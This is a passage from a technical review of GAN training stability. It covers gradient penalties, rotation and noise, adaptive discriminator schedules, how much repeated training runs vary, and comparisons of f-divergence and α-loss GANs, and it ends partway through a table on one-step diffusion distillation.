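According to the theorem, $R_1$ alone is enough near a solution, but early in training, real and generated images are far apart, and a penalty on the discriminator's slope at real images hardly affects its slope at generated ones. In the failed runs, the slope at generated images exploded, and no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented it. In related tests, applying both penalties only once every eight minibatches also caused complete failure on StackedMNIST.

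Despite the ablation result, $R_1$ alone can be enough for stable training. In the same paper, a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, trained stably on face photographs with only $R_1$, reaching an FID of 12.46. Adding the new loss and second penalty lowered this to 11.65, and changing the network architecture lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement on faces therefore came from the architecture, although Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made those changes possible. They give no error bars because, they say, their experiments take days or weeks, so it is unclear how much the difference between 1,000 and 693 modes would vary between runs. Their final StackedMNIST model trained in seven hours, so repeating at least that experiment seems feasible.

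### When noise meets rotation

Rotation also changes how much damage sampling noise does. Suppose that in the one-point example with the linear loss, each gradient has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. Without a penalty, nothing pulls the parameters back, and the errors accumulate for as long as training continues. With a penalty and a small learning rate, the variance of $\theta$ settles at approximately

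$$\eta s^2\Big(\frac1\gamma+\frac\gamma2\Big).$$

The bracket is smallest at $\gamma=\sqrt2$, where it is 1.41, and rises to 10.05 at $\gamma=0.1$, so the same noise leaves seven times as much variance in the weakly damped GAN. A more efficient discriminator loss lowers $s^2$ and a better penalty lowers the bracket. Both reduce the final spread, so the spread alone doesn't show which one changed. Larger batches help separate noise from weak damping because they lower $s^2$ without adding damping. Failures that persist as the batch grows must have a cause other than noise.

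Some methods for stopping rotation work only when there is no noise. The *extragradient* method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to step from the original point. In the noiseless one-point example at $\eta=0.1$, it shrinks the distance to the solution about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) constructs a two-player game in which this method converges with full gradients but moves away from the solution exponentially with minibatch gradients, whatever the step size. This divergence requires noise that grows with the distance from the solution, as it can when different training examples produce different rotations. Constant noise, as in the formula above, couldn't cause it.

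*Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020) tests the two problems separately on a similar game. Its method converged quickly with full gradients. On a version of the game designed to have high variance, the only tested methods that converged were this one and a variance-reduced form of extragradient.

### Deciding when to switch networks

Every GAN also needs a schedule for how many discriminator updates to make per generator update. With too few, the discriminator lags behind the generator, and with too many, gradients can vanish or become erratic again. *Deciding When to Switch* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed schedule with a statistical test.

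The test measures separation, in one version as the discriminator's average output $c$ on real samples minus its average on generated ones. While the discriminator trains, the null hypothesis is that separation is still below a small threshold. Each fresh pair of a real sample $x$ and a generated sample $\tilde x$ gives an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null is true:

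$$\frac{4\,c(x)\,\big(1-c(\tilde x)\big)}{(1+a)^2},$$

where $a$ is the threshold. With $a=0.01$, a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere scores 0.98, and one that outputs 0.9 on the real sample and 0.1 on the generated one scores 3.2. The method multiplies moderated versions of these values over successive updates. When the product reaches 10, training switches to the generator, and a reversed test decides when to switch back. If the null remains true, the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often the algorithm checks it.

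On a mixture of 16 Gaussians, three of four fixed schedules failed to recover the structure, and the adaptive schedule recovered all 16 modes most faithfully. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues ran each method five times until the generator had made 100,000 updates. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best FID in each run:

| Schedule (discriminator : generator) | Original GAN loss | Hinge loss |
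|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 83.4 ± 6.4 | 80.3 ± 8.5 |
| 1 : 1, separate learning rates | 35.0 ± 6.0 | 31.1 ± 5.6 |
| 5 : 1 | 17.5 ± 0.6 | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Adaptive | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 13.2 ± 0.4 |

The adaptive schedule is clearly better than the fixed 5:1 schedule with the original loss, but the difference of 0.3 with the hinge loss, which ignores samples already classified by a wide enough margin, could be due to chance. The adaptive runs may also have used more discriminator updates. In the Gaussian experiment, the later discriminator phases usually ran to the maximum allowed length while the generator often made a single update, so a fixed schedule with a higher ratio might do as well.

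Moving from one to five discriminator updates per generator update has a much larger effect, lowering FID by about 66 points with the same loss and data. The extra updates help the discriminator keep up with the generator, but they also let it average over more minibatches, so the improvement can't be attributed to either cause alone.

The test also fails to detect memorisation, because it redraws its fresh real samples from the training set. A discriminator that has memorised those images therefore appears to have found a genuine difference.

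### Training without a falling divergence

The vanishing-gradient argument treats GAN training as gradient descent on a divergence. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) object in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that training can reach the minimum of the divergence without reducing it at every step.

Their main counterexample uses data on a line in a higher-dimensional space and a generator whose samples start on a parallel line. Because the lines don't touch, JS is $\ln2$ and doesn't change if the generated line moves slightly closer, so gradient descent on JS would never move it. A non-saturating GAN nevertheless moved the generated line onto the data. Its discriminator was a small network that was never fully optimised, so its output could still slope across the gap between the lines.

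In these synthetic problems, Fedus and colleagues found that the non-saturating GAN fit the data worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. A gradient penalty reduced this effect. The non-saturating GAN also did worse in higher dimensions when the learning rate stayed fixed, so its success on parallel lines doesn't show that a GAN can solve the problem reliably, only that it can solve it.

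They also added the WGAN-GP penalty to the non-saturating GAN. The penalty was originally justified by the Wasserstein distance, which the non-saturating loss does not use, but it still made training less sensitive to settings on both synthetic data and images. A penalty from another GAN variant, DRAGAN, had a similar effect. The benefit of WGAN-GP may therefore come more from its penalty than from its choice of distance.

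This limits what divergence estimation can explain. The efficiency results of Shen and colleagues describe how precisely a GAN estimates its target once training reaches it, but don't predict whether training will reach it. Far from the target, a more accurate discriminator can be less useful, as the parallel lines example shows. Discriminator noise still matters because the generator follows $\nabla_xD$ whatever path training takes, so random errors in that slope disturb its steps. Near the solution, these errors also determine part of the final spread. But when a new loss makes training more stable, the improvement alone doesn't show that the divergence estimate became less noisy, because the loss may also have changed the gradient's size, the speed of rotation or the damping.

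## How much repeated training runs differ

Noise in the discriminator is only one possible reason that two runs of the same GAN recipe end with different FIDs. The typical size of the difference is also hard to measure, because estimating a standard deviation takes many runs and most GAN studies have the compute for only a few.

### Fifty retrainings of eight models

Lucic and colleagues compared seven GAN losses with a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct images and has no discriminator. All eight models used similar networks. For each model and data set, they tried 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, then trained the model 50 more times with the best combination, using new initial weights each time. They kept everything else fixed, including the order of the training images.

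The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 and the CoV on all four data sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes. An asterisk marks results with significant outlier runs.

| Model | FID, CIFAR-10 | CoV, CIFAR-10 | CoV, MNIST | CoV, Fashion-MNIST | CoV, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (minimax) GAN | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| Non-saturating GAN | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 3% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
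| Least-squares GAN | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 55% | 8%* | 7% | 5%* |
| Wasserstein GAN | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Wasserstein GAN, gradient penalty | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 2% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| DRAGAN | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 3% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| BEGAN | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 2% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Variational autoencoder | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 7% | 3% | 2% | 4% |

On CIFAR-10, six of the seven GANs varied less than the autoencoder, but on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST every GAN had a higher coefficient of variation (CoV) than the autoencoder, and on CelebA five of the seven did. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training adds no spread of its own. The autoencoder's lower CoV on the other three data sets is partly due to its poor scores, because the CoV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. On Fashion-MNIST, its standard deviation of 1.2 is within the GANs' range of 0.9 to 2.2, but its mean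 FID is about twice theirs or more.

The study therefore shows that a GAN can be about as repeatable as a non-adversarial model when training succeeds, but not that it usually is. That condition matters because Lucic and colleagues excluded outliers from these figures. The least-squares GAN looks ordinary on MNIST and CelebA only because its worst runs were excluded.

### Spread and failure

On CIFAR-10 the least-squares GAN has no asterisk but a CoV of 55%. A few failures could produce that figure. If a fraction $q$ of runs fails, and failed runs score $\Delta$ higher than the rest, the failures raise the mean FID by $q\Delta$ and by themselves give a standard deviation of

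$$\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

If 5 of 50 runs fail and score 160 higher than the rest, the failures raise the mean by 16 and the standard deviation is 48. The reported 87.1 ± 47.5 could therefore come from 45 good runs near 71 and five failures near 231. It could also come from a wide spread across all 50 runs, and readers can't tell which from the mean and standard deviation alone.

In *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, Filippone and Linhard (2025) trained each GAN with five seeds and scored each trained network on three sets of 10,000 images. Their basic relativistic GAN had an FID of 101.8 ± 184.3 on MNIST. Four good runs near 10 and one failed run near 470 would give almost exactly these two numbers. A score of 10 is plausible for a good run, because the same GAN scored 9.2 ± 0.9 with an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss.

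The Wasserstein GAN scored 8.4 ± 0.4 on MNIST with no sign of failure. But the loss may not be the reason, because this GAN also had a learning rate five times as high, an added penalty, and five discriminator updates per generator update instead of one.

Failure rates can differ greatly between GANs. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) compares two models trained on face photographs. About half the runs of an unconditional BigGAN, which generates images without class labels, failed to converge, while repeated runs of StyleGAN2 reached nearly identical FIDs. The models differ in architecture, loss and regularisation, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the failures.

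Some studies leave failed runs out of their results. The benchmark *StudioGAN* (2022) averages three runs on CIFAR-10 but restarted any experiment that collapsed early, so its averages exclude those failures and don't show how many attempts were needed. *GraN-GAN* (2021) instead reports how many of three CIFAR-10 runs diverged, which it defines as reaching an FID of 40 or more. Under one aggressive setting, a GAN with spectral normalisation diverged in all three runs.

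A small spread can also hide a failure that every run shares. *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI* (2026) trained generators with three seeds on small fractions of its data and used their images to help train a classifier. With 5% of the data, the classifier's accuracy varied by at most 0.023 between generator seeds, but the generators produced blurry, nearly identical images. The accuracy may have been stable because such images contribute little to the classifier.

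### Later GANs

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN and trained most versions of it from eight random initialisations. The table compares one of those versions with later models trained several times on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Data | Runs | FID | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | ImageNet, 128 × 128 | 8 | 8.51 ± 0.32 | 3.8% |
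| StyleGAN2 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 8.32 ± 0.09 | 1.1% |
| StyleGAN2, augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5.33 ± 0.35 | 6.6% |
| StyleGAN2, augmentation and tuning | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2.92 ± 0.05 | 1.7% |
| Wasserstein GAN | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 40.1 ± 1.5 | 3.7% |
| Relativistic GAN | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 21.0 ± 1.7 | 8.1% |

The StyleGAN2 figures come from the limited-data study, and the last two rows from Filippone and Linhard. Augmentation means randomly altering both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, which makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise the real ones. It improved StyleGAN2's FID considerably, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.09 to 0.35, so a better model isn't always more repeatable.

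These numbers don't include late failures. The StyleGAN2 study used each run's best score, and Brock and colleagues scored BigGAN just before it collapsed. They trained five versions of BigGAN eight times each, and all five eventually collapsed, on average after 152,000 to 371,000 updates depending on the version. For each version, the standard deviation of the collapse time was at most 8% of its mean. Collapse was a predictable result of the recipe, even though scores just before it varied by only a few per cent.

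Three runs, a common number in recent work, give only a very rough estimate of spread. *Midpoint Generative Models* (2026) describes an image model trained with the help of a second network, called a critic. Three seeds gave CIFAR-10 FIDs of 2.27, 2.24 and 2.29, and the paper infers from them that results depend little on the seed. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the CoV runs from 0.6% to 7%, a range that includes the CoVs of nearly all the successful GANs in the table above.

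Failure rates are even harder to estimate. Three successes in three runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%. *HMB-GAN* (2026), which generates vector shapes, also uses three runs for each of its two models.

Many applied studies report fewer than three runs. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of GANs for detecting and countering attacks, found repeated runs in only 16 of 231 experiments and explicit random seeds in only two.

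### What larger batches did

Brock and colleagues found that larger batches, which reduce noise in minibatch gradients, improved scores but made collapse more likely. Raising the batch size from 256 to 2,048 lowered FID from 18.65 to 12.39, but training with the largest batch collapsed after 732,000 updates, while the smaller batches remained stable for a million. If gradient noise caused most of the instability, larger batches should have made training more stable. These runs were not repeated eight times, but they show that less gradient noise doesn't guarantee stability.

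Damping with an $R_1$ penalty did prevent collapse, but it lowered the Inception score. A penalty of strength 10 stabilised training and reduced the score by 45%. A strength of 1, the lowest that avoided sudden collapse, reduced it by 20%. This stabilising effect fits Mescheder and colleagues' explanation based on rotation better than one based on minibatch noise, although the penalty also limits how closely the discriminator can fit the training images.

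The discriminator was memorising its training images. Before training collapsed, it classified more than 98% of ImageNet's training images correctly but only 50–55% of the validation images. Larger batches can't fix this, because they are drawn from the same training images.

Filippone and Linhard also tried a larger batch with their Wasserstein GAN. On CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 images barely changed the CoV (3.7% to 3.6%), but the mean FID rose from 40.1 to 107.1. The larger batch gives only a quarter as many updates for the same number of passes through the data, so those models were probably undertrained. This makes it hard to tell from the result whether noise caused the original spread.

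### A non-adversarial comparison

The most detailed measurement of run-to-run variance is for SiT, a transformer trained without a discriminator. SiT is trained by flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network learns to turn noise gradually into an image. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one version of SiT on ImageNet with different seeds, then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each copy.

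The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.438 (1.26% of the average) between trained copies and 0.137 between image sets from the same copy. Retraining therefore moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images did, so an error bar based only on new images misses most of the variation.

Training had three deliberate sources of randomness. Dufour and colleagues varied each one alone while holding the other two fixed:

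| What changed between runs | Standard deviation | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added to images during training | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the data | 0.221 | 51% |

The shares add up to more than 100% partly because standard deviations don't add. Variances add if the sources act independently, but adding the three variances here gives a combined standard deviation of 0.50, which is still above 0.438. Interactions between the sources can explain the excess. For example, if certain initial weights do well only with a certain data order, that effect is included in the variation measured in both experiments.

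With about 25 runs per row, each standard deviation has a standard error of roughly 14%. The excess could therefore also be due to chance, and so could the ranking of training noise above initial weights. But Dufour and colleagues found clear interactions in a separate experiment that paired 10 sets of initial weights with 15 combinations of data order and training noise. The set of weights with the best average FID ranked first in only 5 of the 15 combinations.

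They also repeated training 24 times with every seed fixed, leaving only rounding differences from running on several processors. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their size, but the FID's standard deviation was just 0.047. GANs may react differently. *StudioGAN* reports occasional unexpected failures when training at lower numerical precision, and suggests that even tiny changes to the gradients may have large effects on GANs. Repeating the fixed-seed experiment with GANs could test this.

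Making SiT larger or training it longer didn't reliably reduce the relative spread between runs. The coefficient of variation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% across four model sizes and up to two million updates. SiT isn't trained adversarially, but at the highest learning rate tested, 3 of 10 runs of the smallest model and 1 of 10 runs of the largest still diverged.

SiT's 1.26% is not directly comparable with the 2–5% of most GANs in Lucic and colleagues' CIFAR-10 column, because the two studies measured different things. Lucic and colleagues changed only the initial weights, for which the SiT figure is 0.85%. They took the best score of each run and left out outliers, both of which tend to reduce the spread. They also scored 10,000 images instead of 50,000, which adds noise. The two studies used different data sets and networks.

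StyleGAN2's coefficients of variation on CIFAR-10, 1.1% and 1.7%, fall within SiT's range. Each comes from five runs, so the true values could be nearly three times as high. They are still evidence against the claim that every GAN is much less repeatable than a flow-matching model.

### Isolating the discriminator

None of these studies changes only how the discriminator estimates the density ratio. The small-network test by Huang and colleagues comes closer than most, because it keeps the architecture fixed and records divergence as a failure. But it changes the generator's loss as well as the discriminator's, and the paper doesn't report the number of repeats. In the schedule comparison by Kim and colleagues, the original GAN's CoV on CIFAR-10 was 17% with equal numbers of updates and separate learning rates, and 3% with five discriminator updates per generator update. Training the discriminator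 differently can evidently change the spread a great deal, but adding updates doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator's noise.

A cleaner experiment would compare AGE with an f-GAN for the same divergence, so that only the discriminator's loss differs. Reverse KL is the most useful choice because the two methods should, in theory, differ greatly in efficiency, and it avoids the extreme generator weights of forward KL. JS with $\lambda=1$ would serve as a check, because the two methods coincide there and any difference must be due to chance.

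The speed of rotation can differ between losses at the same learning rate, so each method should get the same budget for tuning its learning rates. The final comparison should use seeds that weren't used for tuning.

The experiment should also vary $\lambda$ by giving the discriminator more generated images per real one. For an f-GAN, this leaves the exact loss unchanged and reduces only the sampling noise, so a drop in failures would point to noise as a cause. Results for the logistic loss are harder to interpret because changing $\lambda$ also changes the loss's weights. Adam complicates both cases because it scales each step using the recent size of the gradient, which includes noise. Repeating part of the experiment with plain gradient descent would help show Adam's effect.

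Repeated runs should vary the real data as well as the seed, and CelebA is large enough for this. One could split 160,000 of its images into 20 separate training sets of 8,000, train on each set with five different seeds, and keep the remaining 42,599 images for scoring. Differences between seeds on the same set would measure the randomness of training, and any additional differences between sets would measure the effect of the data. Memorisation is likely with small training sets, so the experiment should also track the discriminator's accuracy on real images it hasn't seen.

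FID alone isn't enough to measure how much repeated runs differ, because two generators can have the same FID while missing different parts of the data. Comparing the average Inception features of each generator's samples with those of the real data would show whether the generators err in the same direction.

This design needs 100 runs per method. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 30% with 80% power takes about 60 independent runs per method, so 100 leaves some margin. The 20 training sets should be enough to detect a doubling of the spread between sets, provided that differences between seeds are small. They are too few to detect an advantage as small as AGE's under JS in the wrong-mean problem. *(α_D, α_G)-GANs* (2023) set a precedent for this number of runs by using 100 seeds per setting on Stacked MNIST.

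Every run should use the same number of updates, with no restarts and no choice of best checkpoint. Failure should be defined in advance, and the report should give the failure rate separately from the spread among successful runs. If the logistic loss reduced the spread between training sets but left the failure rate unchanged, its main benefit would be statistical efficiency. If it mainly prevented failures, large sample weights would be a more likely explanation, and recording the largest weight in each batch could test this.

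A first step that takes much less compute is to freeze a partly trained generator and train several new discriminators against it with each loss, using fresh real and generated images every time. The variance of $\nabla_xD$ across these discriminators, measured at a fixed set of images, would show whether the logistic loss gives a deep discriminator a less noisy slope. This test wouldn't show how much a less noisy slope matters over a full training run, but if the slopes were equally noisy, there would be little reason to expect the logistic loss to be more efficient in the full experiment.

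## What has been reported about the stability of f-divergence GANs

Researchers have built GANs from many f-divergences, but few have counted how often training fails under each one. Much of the evidence comes from image quality in a single run. The largest repeated-run study tunes a loss that includes squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon as special cases, and its most stable settings are not the ones one would choose for statistical efficiency.

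### The first f-GANs

In 2016, Nowozin and colleagues tested f-GANs on a problem with a known answer. A third of the data came from a narrow Gaussian centred at −1 and the rest from a wide one centred at 2. The generator could produce only a single Gaussian, so its best fit depended on the divergence:

| Divergence | Best mean | Mean after training | Best standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
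| JS | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.63 |

A generator trained with forward KL matches the overall mean and spread of the data, while one trained with reverse KL settles closer to the wide cluster. Each divergence was lowest for the generator trained on it. For example, forward KL was 0.281 for the forward-KL generator and 0.352 for the reverse-KL generator.

Training came close to the right mean each time, but this was an easy test of stability. The data were one-dimensional, and each batch held 1,024 real and 1,024 generated samples. The density ratio at the forward-KL optimum never exceeds 5, so no sample gets an extreme weight there.

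On MNIST digits, Nowozin and colleagues trained each GAN for an hour and then estimated how probable it made the test images, using a kernel density estimate from about 16,000 generated samples. Higher scores are better:

| Objective | Mean log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|
| Pearson chi-squared | 429 |
| Forward KL | 416 |
| JS | 367 |
| Reverse KL | 319 |
| Original GAN | 305 |
| Neyman chi-squared | 300 |
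| Squared Hellinger | −708 |
| Jeffreys (the sum of both KLs) | −2,101 |

Repeated runs differed by up to 50 nats, and Nowozin and colleagues did not consider the results conclusive. The JS and original GAN objectives differ only by the constant $2\ln 2$, so their gradients are identical, yet their scores differ by 62 nats. Chance differences of this size could explain the order of JS, reverse KL, the original GAN and Neyman, and more than half of forward KL's lead over the original GAN.

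The scores for squared Hellinger and Jeffreys are far too low for that explanation. Those runs probably failed, but the paper doesn't discuss why. Both discriminator losses contain exponentials, which can produce very large updates, but the forward-KL loss also contains an exponential and did well.

The names of f-GANs can also be misleading. Nowozin and colleagues extended the non-saturating trick to other f-GANs by training the generator to maximise the discriminator's output $V$ on generated samples, and found it useful. A GAN trained this way takes only its discriminator loss from the divergence in its name. With the forward-KL discriminator, every generated sample gets a weight of 1, which gives the reverse-KL generator step. With the reverse-KL discriminator, the weight is $1/r$, which belongs to a chi-squared divergence.

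The last experiment used 168,103 classroom photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scene images. Nowozin and colleagues trained the same network with the original GAN, forward-KL and squared Hellinger objectives and judged the samples equally realistic. They show 16 images per objective, too few to reveal most missing modes. They also found gradient clipping useful on this data set, and clipping limits the large updates that would otherwise distinguish the losses.

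The paper also proves that updating both networks at once converges near a solution, assuming that the objective curves upwards in every generator parameter and downwards in every discriminator parameter. This assumption can't hold if the generator matches the data exactly, because the ideal discriminator is then constant and the objective doesn't change with $\theta$. The assumption also fails in the one-point example, where training spirals outwards. The theorem therefore doesn't show that f-GANs are stable in general.

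### Scaling the divergences and adding noise

Near the solution, f-divergences differ only by the factor $f''(1)$. Shannon removes this difference by scaling every $f$ so that $f''(1)=1$. Without this scaling, two GANs trained at the same learning rate may give different results only because one took larger steps.

After scaling, the divergences differ mainly where the density ratio is very large or very small. Shannon describes this with two "tail weights", which measure how fast $f''$ grows or shrinks at each extreme. Differences in stability should therefore appear mostly early in training, or later if the generator still misses part of the data.

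Besides pairing the reverse-KL generator step with the JS discriminator loss, Shannon recommends adding random noise inside the generator and to its output, with the amount of output noise learned during training. Forward KL is infinite for an ordinary image generator because its images fill almost none of the available space. Output noise spreads the images out, which makes forward KL finite.

A finite divergence can still be impossible to estimate. For example, two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.01 and means 1 apart have a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, which is far too large to estimate directly. The noise would have to be fairly large to help the discriminator, and that much noise would blur the images. Shannon's report contains no experiments, so it leaves both proposals untested.

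### A loss that runs from Hellinger to total variation

Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*, replace the logistic loss with *α-loss*. If the discriminator gives probability $t$ to a sample's correct label, the loss is

$$\ell_\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\Big(1-t^{\,(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes $-\ln t$, the logistic loss. At $\alpha=\frac12$ it is $1/t-1$, and as $\alpha\to\infty$ it approaches $1-t$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how heavily the loss penalizes a confident mistake. For $t=0.01$, the loss is 99 at $\alpha=\frac12$, 4.6 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.99 as $\alpha\to\infty$.

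With an ideal discriminator, the GAN minimises the squared Hellinger distance at $\alpha=\frac12$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence at $\alpha=1$ and total variation (half the integral of $|p^*-p_\theta|$) as $\alpha\to\infty$, up to constants. Welfert and colleagues prove that if any symmetric f-divergence in a broad class approaches zero during training, all the others in the class do too. The theorem covers every divergence in the α family, so any advantage of one $\alpha$ over another has to come from how training gets to the solution.

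The ideal discriminator output is $D=\alpha\ln r$. Lowering $\alpha$ moves the ideal probability that a sample is real closer to $\frac12$. Where $r=0.01$, this probability is 0.0099 at $\alpha=1$ but 0.091 at $\alpha=\frac12$.

The discriminator and the generator can use different values, $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_G$. In the non-saturating version, the generator minimises $\ell_{\alpha_G}(c)$, where $c$ is the probability the discriminator gives to "real". The chain rule has three parts:

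- The slope of the loss with respect to $c$ is $-c^{-1/\alpha_G}$.
- The slope of $c$ with respect to $D$ is $c(1-c)$.
- For an ideal discriminator, $\nabla_xD=\alpha_D\nabla_x\ln r$.

Multiplying them gives the direction in which a generated sample moves:

$$-\nabla_x\ell_{\alpha_G}(c)=\alpha_D\,(1-c)\,c^{\,1-1/\alpha_G}\;\nabla_x\ln r .$$

Everything in front of $\nabla_x\ln r$ is a positive number, so the two parameters change how far a sample moves but not its direction. The original, saturating generator loss gives the same formula with $c$ and $1-c$ exchanged. With $\alpha_G=1$, the multipliers are:

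| Generator loss | $\alpha_D$ | At $r=0.01$ | At $r=1$ | At $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Saturating | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Non-saturating | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| Non-saturating | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

Lowering $\alpha_D$ makes the weights more equal, so obviously fake samples get more of the gradient needed to improve them under the saturating loss and dominate the update less under the non-saturating loss.

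Each sample's gradient keeps its direction, but weighting the samples differently can change the direction of the combined update to the generator's shared parameters. Welfert and colleagues use this effect to explain oscillation. In their example, 90% of generated samples are near the data and 10% are far away. The non-saturating loss gives the distant samples the steepest gradients, and the update that moves them toward the data also pushes the nearby samples away from it.

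### Two hundred runs on a ring

The first experiment used eight tight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. Welfert and colleagues trained each GAN 200 times with different initial weights. They counted a run as a success if all eight clusters contained a generated sample within three standard deviations of the centre, and as a failure if none did. This is a lenient test, since one sample is enough to cover a cluster. With the saturating loss and $\alpha_G=1$, the results were:

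| $\alpha_D$ | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original GAN) | 47% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% |

At $\alpha_D=0.3$, the success rate reached 87% and the failure rate fell to 2%. With 200 runs per setting, the standard error of each success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the trend.

With the non-saturating loss, no runs failed completely, but the original GAN covered all eight clusters in only 22% of runs. The best of 48 settings, $\alpha_D=0.5$ with $\alpha_G=1.2$, reached 45%. That gain is about five standard errors, too large to result from picking the best setting. Smaller differences are less reliable. For instance, $\alpha_D=1.2$ with $\alpha_G=1$ scored 32%, although the general pattern favours values below 1.

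Switching from the saturating to the non-saturating loss thus eliminated total failures but cut the rate of full coverage by more than half. This fits the multipliers above, because the non-saturating loss gives very little weight to samples in a region that the generator has almost missed. Which loss ranks higher therefore depends on whether a study counts only total failures or only full coverage.

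The success of $\alpha_D=0.5$ is hard to explain by statistical efficiency. This setting gives the squared Hellinger discriminator loss, apart from a factor of two in $D$. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the logistic loss is the statistically efficient one, and the Hellinger loss had 29% more variance in the two-Gaussian simulation by Shen and colleagues. Yet the Hellinger loss failed much less often than the logistic loss on the ring, even though it should be noisier.

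Slower rotation doesn't explain the result either, because in the one-point example, lowering $\alpha_D$ from 1 to 0.5 makes the two networks circle each other about 1.4 times as fast at the same learning rate, though the Adam optimiser used on the ring would partly cancel this difference. More even generator weights are a more plausible explanation. One could test this by doubling the $\alpha_D=0.5$ discriminator's output before the generator uses it. An ideal discriminator would then give the generator the same gradient as at $\alpha_D=1$, and only the discriminator's loss would differ.

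The efficiency theory describes a discriminator near its optimum. Early training on well-separated clusters is far from that, so the theory isn't refuted. Welfert and colleagues also derive a finite-sample bound on the generator's error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of real samples. The bound contains the generator's loss but not the discriminator's, so it can't explain why $\alpha_D$ had such a large effect. They attribute this gap to their method of proof and expect that a tighter bound exists.

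### Photographs and learning rates

Welfert and colleagues then trained convolutional GANs on CelebA faces and LSUN classrooms with the non-saturating loss, using 50 seeds per setting and 100 epochs. They report the percentage of runs with an FID below 80 for CelebA and below 800 for LSUN. With $\alpha_G=1$:

| Data | Learning rate | $\alpha_D=1$ | $\alpha_D=0.7$ | $\alpha_D=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
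| CelebA | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| CelebA | 0.0002 | 93.2% | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 0.0006 | 59.5% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| CelebA | 0.001 | 54.8% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| LSUN | 0.0001 | 92.0% | 90.2% | 95.7% |
| LSUN | 0.0002 | 36.2% | 80.4% | 90.4% |
| LSUN | 0.0005 | 12.2% | 55.1% | 66.0% |

At the lowest learning rate, the original GAN is about as reliable as the others. A lower $\alpha_D$ makes training more reliable at higher learning rates, which is useful when the right rate is unknown. But someone who has already tuned the learning rate may gain little.

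Higher learning rates increase both the effect of gradient noise and how fast rotation grows, so these results don't show which problem $\alpha_D$ reduced. The thresholds are also lenient. The LSUN threshold, an FID of 800, is worse than any score mentioned so far, including those of failed runs, so the LSUN figures measure only how often training avoids extreme failure.

The number of scored runs evidently varied as well. With exactly 50 runs, every percentage would be a multiple of 2, but 59.5% isn't. It fits 25 out of 42, for example. If the missing runs were failures, the true success rates are lower than reported.

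The least-squares GAN matched the best α-loss GANs on CelebA and beat them on LSUN, where it scored almost the same at the two lowest learning rates. In Lucic and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, however, it was by far the least repeatable GAN. Different networks and settings could explain the contrast, but a stability ranking can transfer poorly from one setup to another. Welfert and colleagues didn't test Wasserstein GANs, which need a different training procedure, or RényiGAN, which they mention as another design with separate objectives for the two networks.

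### Divergences in one-step diffusion models

Xu and colleagues compared divergences in f-distill, their method for imitating a diffusion model in one step. The discriminator, which supplies only the sample weights, always uses the original GAN loss, as in AGE at $\lambda=1$. The divergence therefore affects only the generator's update. The table gives FIDs for three training sets, the last of which, COYO-700M, is a very large collection of captioned web images:

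| Divergence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | COYO-700M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.92 | 1.21 | 8.70 |
| JS | 2.00 | 1.16 | 7.45 |
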